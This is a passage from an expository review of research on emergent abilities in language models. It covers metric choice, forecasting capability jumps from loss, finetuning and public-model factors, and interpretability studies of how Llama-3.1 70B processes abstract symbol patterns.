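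Edit distance has its own problems. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) applied it to word unscrambling. Exact match jumped, while edit distance improved steadily and then levelled off. The two scores were only weakly related, and edit distance did not reliably separate easy words from hard ones. If edit distance measures something other than the ability to unscramble words, its smooth curve is weak evidence that the ability improves smoothly.

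### Probabilities in multiple-choice tests

For the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues measured the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separately. Both rose with scale at first. This was possible, even though the probabilities must add up to one, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. At a certain scale the two averages diverged, and accuracy rose substantially.

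A smooth improvement in loss or Brier score can partly reflect a decline in overconfidence, which complicates the metric argument. Suppose one model always gives 99% to one of two options but picks the right one only half the time, while a second always gives 50% to each. The second model is no better at identifying the right option, but its average loss is 0.69 instead of 2.31, and its Brier score is 0.25 instead of 0.49 (lower is better for both). Some of LaMDA's smooth progress under the Brier score may have come from such a decline, in which case the point where the curves parted is better evidence of when the models began to solve the task.

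*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on multiple-choice tests, qualified the earlier argument. It tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and traced how a score is calculated. The calculation starts with the probability that a model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write next. The researchers then rescale the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 100%, and mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

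On one set of science questions, the first quantity's correlation with training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, this was true of only 40%, and taking the top option as the model's answer weakened the relationship further. The relationship weakened because of the probability on the wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40% answers correctly if three wrong options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one wrong option has the other 60%. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting how a model will divide its probability among the wrong options on each question, and errors in those predictions do not cancel out in the average.

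The Brier score did not solve this problem, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. The 2023 paper had presented it as a score that reveals smooth and predictable progress. Both findings can be true, because an average over many questions can rise smoothly while individual questions remain hard to predict. But together they make switching to a continuous score a less reliable remedy than it first appeared.

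The follow-up is mainly about whether scores are predictable, not whether they rise smoothly. Its main figures use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. A score that stayed almost flat and then jumped would have a perfect rank correlation with compute as long as it never fell. The models also had at most 13 billion parameters, so the study covers little of the range where the scores of GPT-3 and LaMDA jumped.

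### Easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo propose a different reason for flat stretches. An average can stay level because models are getting better at some questions and worse at others. Suppose five models of increasing size score 40, 50, 40, 55 and 75 on easy questions, and 20, 10, 20, 35 and 55 on hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall scores are 30, 30, 30, 45 and 65. The average is flat across the first three models, even though the scores on both easy and hard questions change from each model to the next.

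They found patterns like this in 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks with reported jumps. The tasks included BIG-bench's arithmetic and analogical similarity, and MMLU, a test of more than 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. Their main score is a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the right option's share of the probability. With scale, performance on hard questions tended to fall and then rise, while on easy ones it tended to rise, fall and rise again. The final rise on easy questions began at roughly the scale where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. The opposite trends did not appear on three tasks where scores had risen steadily.

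Small models may do worse on hard questions as they grow because they pick a tempting wrong answer. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". Like the models that kept to the usual value of π, they seem to have followed a familiar association despite the word that changed the question.

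The results on the easy questions are harder to explain. When asked what people make from cacao seeds, three Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order gave "chocolate" a probability of 37%, 71% and 32%, in order of size from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Wu and Lo suggest a parallel with double descent, in which a network's errors fall, rise and fall again as its size increases, but they did not test this.

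The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may have created some of the pattern. A question counted as easy if models below the jump did well on it, so the easy group will include some questions those models got right by luck. The three steadily improving tasks provide a partial check, because sorting their questions the same way did not produce the pattern.

Their results also show that using a continuous score does not always remove the sharp rise. On the main score, performance rose smoothly on a test of Persian reading and knowledge, but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic. When they instead used the right option's probability without rescaling it, the sharp rise disappeared for arithmetic but not for MMLU. This unscaled probability was also less closely related to accuracy.

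Wu and Lo used the opposite trends on easy and hard questions to forecast jumps. They fitted a separate curve to each group, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two. The averaged curve predicted the rise on MMLU, unlike a standard S-shaped curve. But they had chosen the curve shapes to suit patterns they had already seen, and the MMLU forecast failed when they cut off the data slightly earlier and kept the same curve for easy questions.

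### When one wrong symbol spoils the answer

The metric argument is about how suddenly an ability appears, so it gives no reason to doubt that large models have it. A model that gets 99% of digits right can add, even if it learned gradually. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously states that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and Berti and colleagues conclude from their survey that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but leave others.

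A jump in scores can also come from both the scoring rule and a change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how a model might gradually learn several necessary skills and then combine them into a new mechanism, while the benchmark records only pass or fail. Scores would jump in much the same way without the new mechanism, so the jump alone cannot show whether one formed.

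For many tasks the strict score is also the one that matters. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and someone who needs the athlete to clear it cares about that chance. Reasoning is often like this, because one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. If a plan has 200 steps and mistakes are independent, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole plan works from 13% to 82%.

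Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that strict scores are often the best measure of practical usefulness. The blog post adds that researchers may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. They could not have used a smooth score found only afterwards to predict the jump.

Partial credit can even reward a model for ignoring a symbol. In the earlier problem 466 + 214 ->, where the answer is 681, a model that reads the arrow as an ordinary equals sign will answer 680. If each digit is a token, two of its three tokens are right, although it has missed the only unfamiliar part of the problem. Its edit distance could improve smoothly as it learned to add, even if it never learned what the arrow meant. Exact match would count 680 as wrong, but it would also count as wrong the answer of a model that understood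 the arrow and made a mistake in the sum. A more useful measure would compare the probabilities of 681 and 680 at each model size, which would credit gradual progress on the meaning of the arrow separately from progress in arithmetic.

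## Predicting the jump from training loss and from smaller models

A steep rise in ability can still be predictable. Water in a freezer turns to ice abruptly, but its temperature shows that the change is coming. Time in the freezer is a less reliable guide because freezers differ. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many readers took the 2022 definition of emergent abilities as evidence that nobody can forecast them. Several groups have since looked for a better predictor than model size.

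### Ability plotted against training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against each model's cross-entropy loss in training. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three long runs, at 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, about every 43 billion tokens, so each run gave many points on the graph.

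On eight of the 12 datasets tested, including ones for trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, the models' scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The three models rose above chance at about the same loss despite their different sizes. When scores were plotted against training compute instead, the three models followed separate curves on most tasks.

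The scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the graphs show a bend rather than a jump. The bend remained when Du and colleagues tried two continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. The average probability of the correct option stayed near 25% and started to rise at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but that may only have reflected declining overconfidence. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so a model that always gives 25% to each option scores 0.75, and no score was better than that before the threshold.

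This is a direct reply to the metric argument, since LaMDA's jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that on those four tasks, too, only the largest model did better than guessing.

The evidence for a bend at the threshold comes from the three long runs, because the 28 smaller models never clearly scored above chance on the four datasets. The agreement among those datasets is also less surprising than it looks, since two are exams of the same kind and one is a translation of another. None of the 12 datasets tests arbitrary symbols, though the team saw similar bends on three BIG-bench tasks.

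### Why loss may be a better axis, and where it fails

Parameter count leaves out how long and how well a model was trained. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because it had seen more text and its developers had filtered that text better. Loss reflects all of these influences at once. It can also explain why an ability seems to need a certain size. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters follows

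L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no model can go below, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, it appears at N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. To reach 2.2, the part above L∞ has to shrink from 0.7 to 0.5, which takes about three times as many parameters. More text would lower the loss too, so the threshold in size would move while the threshold in loss stayed put.

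However, researchers can make this calculation only if they know η, and Du and colleagues estimated it at 2.2 from performance curves that already showed the jump. They say that extrapolating from models with loss above the threshold does not reveal how models below it will perform. Their result therefore lets researchers predict an ability in later models trained in the same way only after an earlier model has shown it.

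Losses are also hard to compare between models. Suppose two models both give "blick" a probability of one in a hundred, but one reads it as a single token and the other as two. The first model's loss on the word is 4.6 per token, while the second's averages 2.3. A threshold of 2.2 therefore cannot be applied directly to a model that splits text differently. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on the same public text and correcting for the size of its vocabulary.

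Two models with the same loss on the same outside text can still differ in what else they can do, because their training data differs. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, that differ only in their training text. Version 2 rose above chance at a higher loss than version 1 on both MMLU and a common-sense test. This matters for symbol tasks, which make up little of ordinary text and may depend heavily on how much code or mathematics the training data contains.

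### Measuring tiny success rates

Small models that seem to fail completely may still succeed occasionally, and researchers could measure those rare successes and extrapolate from them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, using a method called PassUntil. A model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, until one or two answers are right. If it needs K tries to get r right answers, its estimated success rate is r/K. The limit was usually 100,000 tries, so the method could detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

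The team then assumed, as Schaeffer and colleagues had, that the loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly with size. The success rate of a model with N parameters should then be

P(N) = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α depend on the task. On a graph of log(−log P) against log N, this is a straight line, which the researchers can extend to a larger model. They trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text, fitted the curve to six sizes from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. The most accurate version fitted a separate curve to each question, using the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that small models almost never solved.

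| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, series 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs, series 2 | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates, series 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji movie, series 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The most informative result is for emoji movie. A model that succeeds once in about 400 tries would usually score zero on the team's 41 questions with one try at each, yet the success rate was already rising along a predictable curve. But the forecasts covered only a small increase in training compute, since the largest model used about two and a half times as much as the one before it. The largest model still failed at least 94% of the time on every task, so none of the forecasts reached the steep part of a curve.

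PassUntil works poorly on multiple-choice tests because correct guesses are frequent enough to hide small improvements. Lucky guesses can also affect results on other tests if a model gets 100,000 tries. Hu and colleagues left out films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because even a very small model would produce them by accident.

The method worked less well on symbols. Hu and colleagues applied it to BIG-bench's eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, giving four solved examples in each prompt. In one task, 2015-10-22 becomes !10!22!2015!. In another, "r, o, o, m, s" becomes "s, m, o, o, r", and in a third the minus sign means plus, so 10 − 10 is 20. On five of the eight tasks, the curves bent away from the straight line, with success growing faster and faster as models got larger. On some of the other tasks, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 tries.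 On the minus-sign task, larger models appeared to do worse, as on Redefine.

Hu and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, found no sudden jump on these tasks, so a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate. But each of their tests had only 20 questions, and the models were tiny compared with those tested on BIG-bench.

They considered two explanations for the acceleration. The first is that the task has several steps, each improving along its own predictable curve. Easy steps then drive the early gains, and the hardest step eventually limits performance. They proved that this makes growth slow down relative to the formula, so many-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration. The second is that a model contains several mechanisms that can solve the task, and the best one determines the answer. This would make growth speed up.

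Suppose a crude mechanism has a loss of 5 on the whole answer in the smallest model, and the loss falls by 10% each time the model doubles in size. A more general mechanism starts at 8 and falls by 30% per doubling. The first two models would use the crude mechanism and succeed 0.7% and 1.1% of the time. Extending that trend for five more doublings gives 7%, but by then the general mechanism would succeed 39% of the time. A forecast from the small models would miss the rise because it would extrapolate from the crude mechanism.

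A formula that assumes two mechanisms fit the symbol tasks better than the standard one. But it has twice as many adjustable constants and was fitted to at most seven models, so a better fit was likely whether or not the models contain two mechanisms. Hu and colleagues call their test superficial and did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

### Finetuning small models

Snell and colleagues instead finetuned small models, which means training them further on a particular task. OpenLLaMA models began to score above chance at a higher loss when finetuned than when given only examples in the prompt, and more finetuning examples raised this threshold further. The researchers measured how the threshold moved as they reduced the number of examples, then extrapolated to the handful that fit in a prompt.

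They described the score of a model with loss L by a flat line that turns into a slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the level of the flat part, A is the steepness of the slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. With D finetuning examples, E follows

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict when an ability will appear without finetuning, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

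The researchers made their predictions from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that were still at or very near chance on MMLU, GSM8K, a common-sense test and a test of grammatical judgement. They compared these predictions with the loss at which models of 7 and 13 billion parameters began to improve. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) of the actual value, and some were much closer. The researchers also left out the most advanced checkpoints to measure how far ahead they could predict the improvement. The predictions worked up to 4.3 times the compute ahead on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on grammar and 1.9 times on common sense.

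A tolerance of 0.1 nats can cover a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also predicted when LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter version succeeded only 0.16% of the time. They predicted that this would happen at a loss 0.15 nats lower than that model's, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

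These results show that a flat score can hide usable information about later progress. They also support a threshold effect that is not entirely due to all-or-nothing scoring, because the bend remained on MMLU and the common-sense test when the team measured the probability of the correct answer. But Snell and colleagues do not know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability already there.

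To apply the method to arbitrary symbols, the finetuning examples would have to use many different symbols, as in symbol tuning. If "foo" meant negative in every example, a model could memorise the label.

### Shared factors across public models

A third approach uses existing models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. It then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combined score, roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

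Within each family, the main factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Some families got more ability than others from the same compute, so a graph that plots several families together against size or compute looks scattered. To forecast a new task, Ruan and colleagues combined the three factors into one number and fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of weaker models.

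They tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the first two, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the 47 models already had near-perfect scores. The curves predicted where scores would start rising sharply, even when fitted to models that did only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from training compute had a much higher mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores).

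Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit the new models. With many models plotted, the supposed jumps turned out to be steep but continuous curves.

This kind of forecast predicts one test score from others, so forecasting for a model that does not exist yet requires first predicting its factors from earlier models in its family. The method also needs at least a few weak models to score slightly above chance, whereas Snell and colleagues could work with models that did no better than chance. None of the eight benchmarks tests redefined or meaningless symbols, so a new ability to handle them might depend on something the three factors leave out.

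### How many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why the total loss falls so smoothly if particular abilities appear abruptly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many small, separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some skills help with a large share of all tokens and others with very few. Larger models learn more of them, starting with the most useful.

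Suppose the skill ranked k helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k². The first skill then applies to 61% of tokens, the second to 15% and the thirtieth to 0.07%. Suppose also that the loss on a token is 0 if the model has the necessary skill and 1 otherwise.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need skill 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0 |
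| 80 | 0.008 | 0 |

The average loss roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles, which is a smooth scaling law. Learning skill 30 takes the loss on that skill's tokens from 1 to 0 but lowers the average only from 0.0206 to 0.0199, a drop too small to notice. The average loss falls far more slowly in real models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which means the loss halves only after a roughly 4,000-fold increase in parameters.

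They first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, some common and some rare. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. The total loss fell smoothly with network size and training, while the network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least common. This shows that the explanation can hold when the data have the right structure, which the team had built in here.

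The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They acknowledge that a simpler theory, in which models learn everything gradually, might fit just as well. Some sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run per size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their theory and takes an intermediate view, in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

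If the theory is right, a benchmark score jumps when the task depends on one skill, or on several that a model learns at about the same time, and rises steadily when the model learns those skills at different times. The theory also suggests that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. For arbitrary symbols, they might count passages that define a sign and then use it, as code and algebra often do. Michaud and colleagues have no reliable way to make such estimates yet, and they treat the skills as independent, although learning one may require another.

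### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills build on each other. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first got more than 80% of each task right.

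The models learned the tasks in similar orders. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 if they are identical) averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings, then changes to word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The researchers compared a combined task with its parts in 76 cases. The combined task appeared no earlier than either part in 54 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three.

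The agreement depends on when a task counts as learned. The average correlation fell to 0.50 when Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score without being able to do the task. But tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place in its order, so part of the high correlation may reflect agreement about which tasks are too hard.

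Several of the simple tasks resemble the symbol tests in earlier sections:

- copying a random string such as "gTpigTHK"
- completing the analogy in which abc changes to abd and ijk to ijl
- finding the odd one out among QPPQ, HGHH, TTTU, DDDE and MLMM (the first, because the others all have three letters the same)
- translating "white sheep" into an invented language in which "black sheep" is "dag kip", "white dog" is "tin bud" and "black cow" is "dag stam" (the answer is "tin kip")

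The early appearance of copying is weak evidence that models understand abstract symbols, because an induction head can copy a random string without representing any rule. The odd-one-out task is closer to the ABA problems, since both depend on which letters are the same. The analogy task uses the ordinary alphabet and has only ten questions. None of the chained tasks combines these skills, so the study does not show whether, for instance, models must learn to copy before they can apply a rule to new symbols.

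Liu and colleagues also predicted whole learning curves. For each task, they computed a vector from the model's internal activity while it answered correctly. They estimated the curve of a held-out combined task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions had an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 means the predicted curve rises and falls exactly in step with the real one. The average error in accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points, and it grew by 13.5 points on average when they used only simple tasks for comparison.

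The method uses other tasks' scores from the same stretch of training, and it requires some correct answers to the held-out task. It can fill in the history of a skill that a model already has, but it cannot predict when a model will acquire a new one.

### Forecasts for individual training runs

Forecasts are usually most accurate under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models' accuracy often follows simple curves when researchers train a series of them the same way, but that emergent abilities, noisy metrics and differences in training frequently break those curves in practice. It therefore estimates the highest scores models are likely to reach with a given amount of compute, rather than each model's score. In their survey, Berti and colleagues describe simpler "proxy" tasks whose scores correlate with a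 later ability, and report that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

A curve for the average model also cannot predict when a particular model will change, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that runs of the same size can acquire an ability at different times. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, watched for an internal change that comes before the ability and used it to make a forecast for each run, with a range of uncertainty, in small networks and small language models. To count false alarms, Howe created 33 cases in which the ability could not develop because either the training data lacked something essential or the network's design prevented it.

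The internal change also appeared before the ability in public checkpoints from three model families. In OLMo-2, it was present after a billion tokens, when the ability was still absent. But all the Pythia models Howe examined acquired the ability after the same number of tokens, so Howe could not use them to test whether the method distinguishes runs that acquire it early from those that acquire it late. The method also works only for abilities whose internal precursors researchers have identified, and finding those requires studying how a model processes symbols internally.

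## Looking inside large pretrained models for symbol processing

A correct answer to an ABA problem shows that a model can continue the pattern, but not how it does so. If a model's weights are public, researchers can record its internal activity, change part of it, and see whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1 70B, which completed 95% of their ABA and ABB problems correctly after two examples. They propose that the model turns tokens into roles, predicts the next role, and turns that role back into a token.

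### From tokens to roles and back

Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads. Each layer updates a vector at every position in the prompt. A head compares a "query" vector at one position with a "key" vector at each position up to that point. It outputs a weighted average of "value" vectors, giving most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. Keys and values can carry different information, so a head can select a position using one kind of information and copy another kind from it.

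One of the ABA prompts in the study is built from random word fragments:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right answer is "ks". According to Yang and colleagues, symbol abstraction heads in the early layers compare the tokens within each group. At the second "iac", such a head matches it to the first "iac". The head's output mainly encodes the matching token's position in the group, with little information about the token's identity. The output therefore amounts to "same as the first item", which is role A. In an ABB group, the third token would match the second, and the output would be role B.

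Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They attend to the third item of each completed group and pass on its role, so the final position carries the prediction that an A comes next. Retrieval heads in the later layers use that role to find the matching token in the unfinished group, "ks", and pass it on. Computer scientists call this indirection, because the model locates the answer before fetching it.

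### Patching activity between paired prompts

Yang and colleagues tested this account with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They built pairs of prompts in which the same tokens play different roles.

| Prompt | First group | Second group | Unfinished group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
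| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The two prompts have the same right answer, and each completed group ends in the same token in both, but the final "iac" has role A in one prompt and role B in the other. The researchers ran the model on both prompts and copied a head's output at the end of each completed group from the ABB run into the ABA run. This should make no difference if the output encodes only the token, but if it encodes the role, the model should treat the groups as ABB and move towards "ixe". Carrying over an answer from the ABB run could not cause this shift, because "ixe" is wrong for both prompts.

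They looked for symbolic induction heads with the same pairs, but patched the final position. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens, so one ABA prompt ended in "ks ixe" and the other in "ixe ks". The next role is A in both prompts, but the next token differs, so only patching a head that encodes the token should change the answer.

To measure the effect, they used the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Let c be the original prompt, c\* the same prompt after patching, y the right answer to c, and y\* the answer that the patch should produce. If f(c)[y] is the logit of y, the causal mediation score is

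s = (f(c\*)[y\*] − f(c\*)[y]) − (f(c)[y\*] − f(c)[y])

Suppose patching a head changes the logit of "ks" from 12 to 11 and the logit of "ixe" from 8 to 10. The score is (10 − 11) − (8 − 12) = 3. The patch makes "ixe" about 20 times more likely relative to "ks", but "ks" is still the model's top choice. A head can therefore have a high score even if patching it alone doesn't change the model's answer.

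The results fitted the proposed stages. Copying role information had an effect in early layers at the ends of the completed groups and in middle layers at the final position. Copying token information had an effect in later layers at the final position. In each case, relatively few heads were responsible, and each had a modest effect. The strongest symbol abstraction heads in Llama-3.1 70B scored about 0.5 in this test, which corresponds to multiplying the relative probability of the new answer by about 1.6.

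### How abstract the roles are

If the heads encoded only roles, their output for "iac" as an A would be identical to their output for "ptest" as an A. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and calculated how closely the similarities followed roles and tokens. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlation was 0.56 with roles and 0.24 with tokens. For symbolic induction heads it was 0.69 and 0.03, and for retrieval heads 0.11 and 0.35. This pattern matches the account's prediction, but the abstraction heads clearly keep some information about the token.

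The heads' outputs may still encode the role consistently alongside that information. To check, the researchers trained a linear decoder to tell ABA from ABB using these outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time with symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% with symbolic induction heads.

A decoder shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what the presence of information can establish. The patching results are better evidence here because changing the role information changed the model's output in the predicted direction.

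Yang and colleagues also disabled heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, whichever of the three types they disabled. When they disabled heads at random, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to lower the probability as much. The model evidently depends on the high-scoring heads for this task, though it may also depend on them for many others.

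The early stage often seems to work even when the model answers incorrectly. The correlation between symbol abstraction heads' outputs and the roles was 0.52 when the model answered correctly and 0.47 when it did not. The difference was larger for symbolic induction heads, with correlations of 0.63 for correct answers and 0.49 for incorrect ones.

These roles are less general than the variables in a computer program. In a further test on four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB, the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads mostly encoded an item's position in its group. The heads seem to find the right place by counting along the group, which works because every group has the same layout. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) describes the ABA task as essentially a table with three columns and a copying operation. A model could solve it with the rules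 "copy column one" and "copy column two", without variables that work in any arrangement.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Ordinary induction heads match tokens, not roles. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning, though their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They also suggested that the heads might match tokens loosely as well as exactly, so symbolic induction heads could simply be ordinary induction heads that match loosely.

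Yang and colleagues gave the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each head behaved like an ordinary induction head. These scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the heads' symbolic induction scores, so mostly different heads perform the two functions.

Symbolic induction heads overlap much more with the heads that produce function vectors, which encode the task shown by the examples in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding a function vector to the model's activity can make the model do the task without any examples. To find the heads that produce these vectors, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, restore one head's normal output, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. Across all the heads in Llama-3.1 70B, this measure correlated at 0.86 with the symbolic induction scores. Yang and colleagues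 conclude that the two sets of heads are essentially the same.

This overlap allows a less symbolic interpretation. With only two rules, "the next role is A" and "this is an ABA task" always go together, so patching at the final position cannot distinguish a predicted variable from a task label. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) notes that how models assemble function vectors is only partly understood. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes function-vector heads and ordinary induction heads as distinct but correlated, so the line between the types may be less sharp than the figure of 0.11 suggests.

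Wessel tested the connection causally in Gemma-2 2B. Given a prompt of only two tokens and no examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector for ABA raised this to 86%, while a random vector of the same size left accuracy at 0.5%. With the retrieval heads disabled, the function vector raised accuracy only to 13%. Disabling the symbolic induction heads reduced accuracy less, to 65% on ABA, and left it unchanged at 89% on ABB. The vector can therefore largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn it into a token. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 to get the full effect, so the experiment shows that the later heads can respond to this signal, but they may not normally receive one as strong.

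### Letter strings and word analogies

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on two other kinds of problem, letter strings and word analogies. In the letter strings, either the last letter moved forward in the alphabet (ijk becomes ijl) or the first letter moved back (jkl becomes ikl). Llama-3.1 70B solved 99% of the first type and 82% of the second. In the word analogies, which called for a synonym or an antonym, it ranked the right word above the wrong one 77% of the time for synonyms and 88% for antonyms.

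All of these tasks showed role-related effects in early and middle layers and token-related effects in later ones, but not always in the same heads. The table gives the correlation between heads' scores on different tasks. A value near 1 means that the same heads scored high on both tasks.

| Problems compared | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
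| Letter moves forward and letter moves back | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| ABA/ABB and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ABA/ABB and word analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

The word analogies shared few heads with the ABA and ABB problems. Even between synonyms and antonyms, the symbolic induction heads that mattered most for one tended to matter least for the other. Llama-3.1 70B seems to repeat a similar sequence of steps with partly different components for each kind of relation, whereas a conventional program handles variables the same way whatever they stand for. The evidence for a general symbol processor is therefore weaker than it looks from the ABA results alone.

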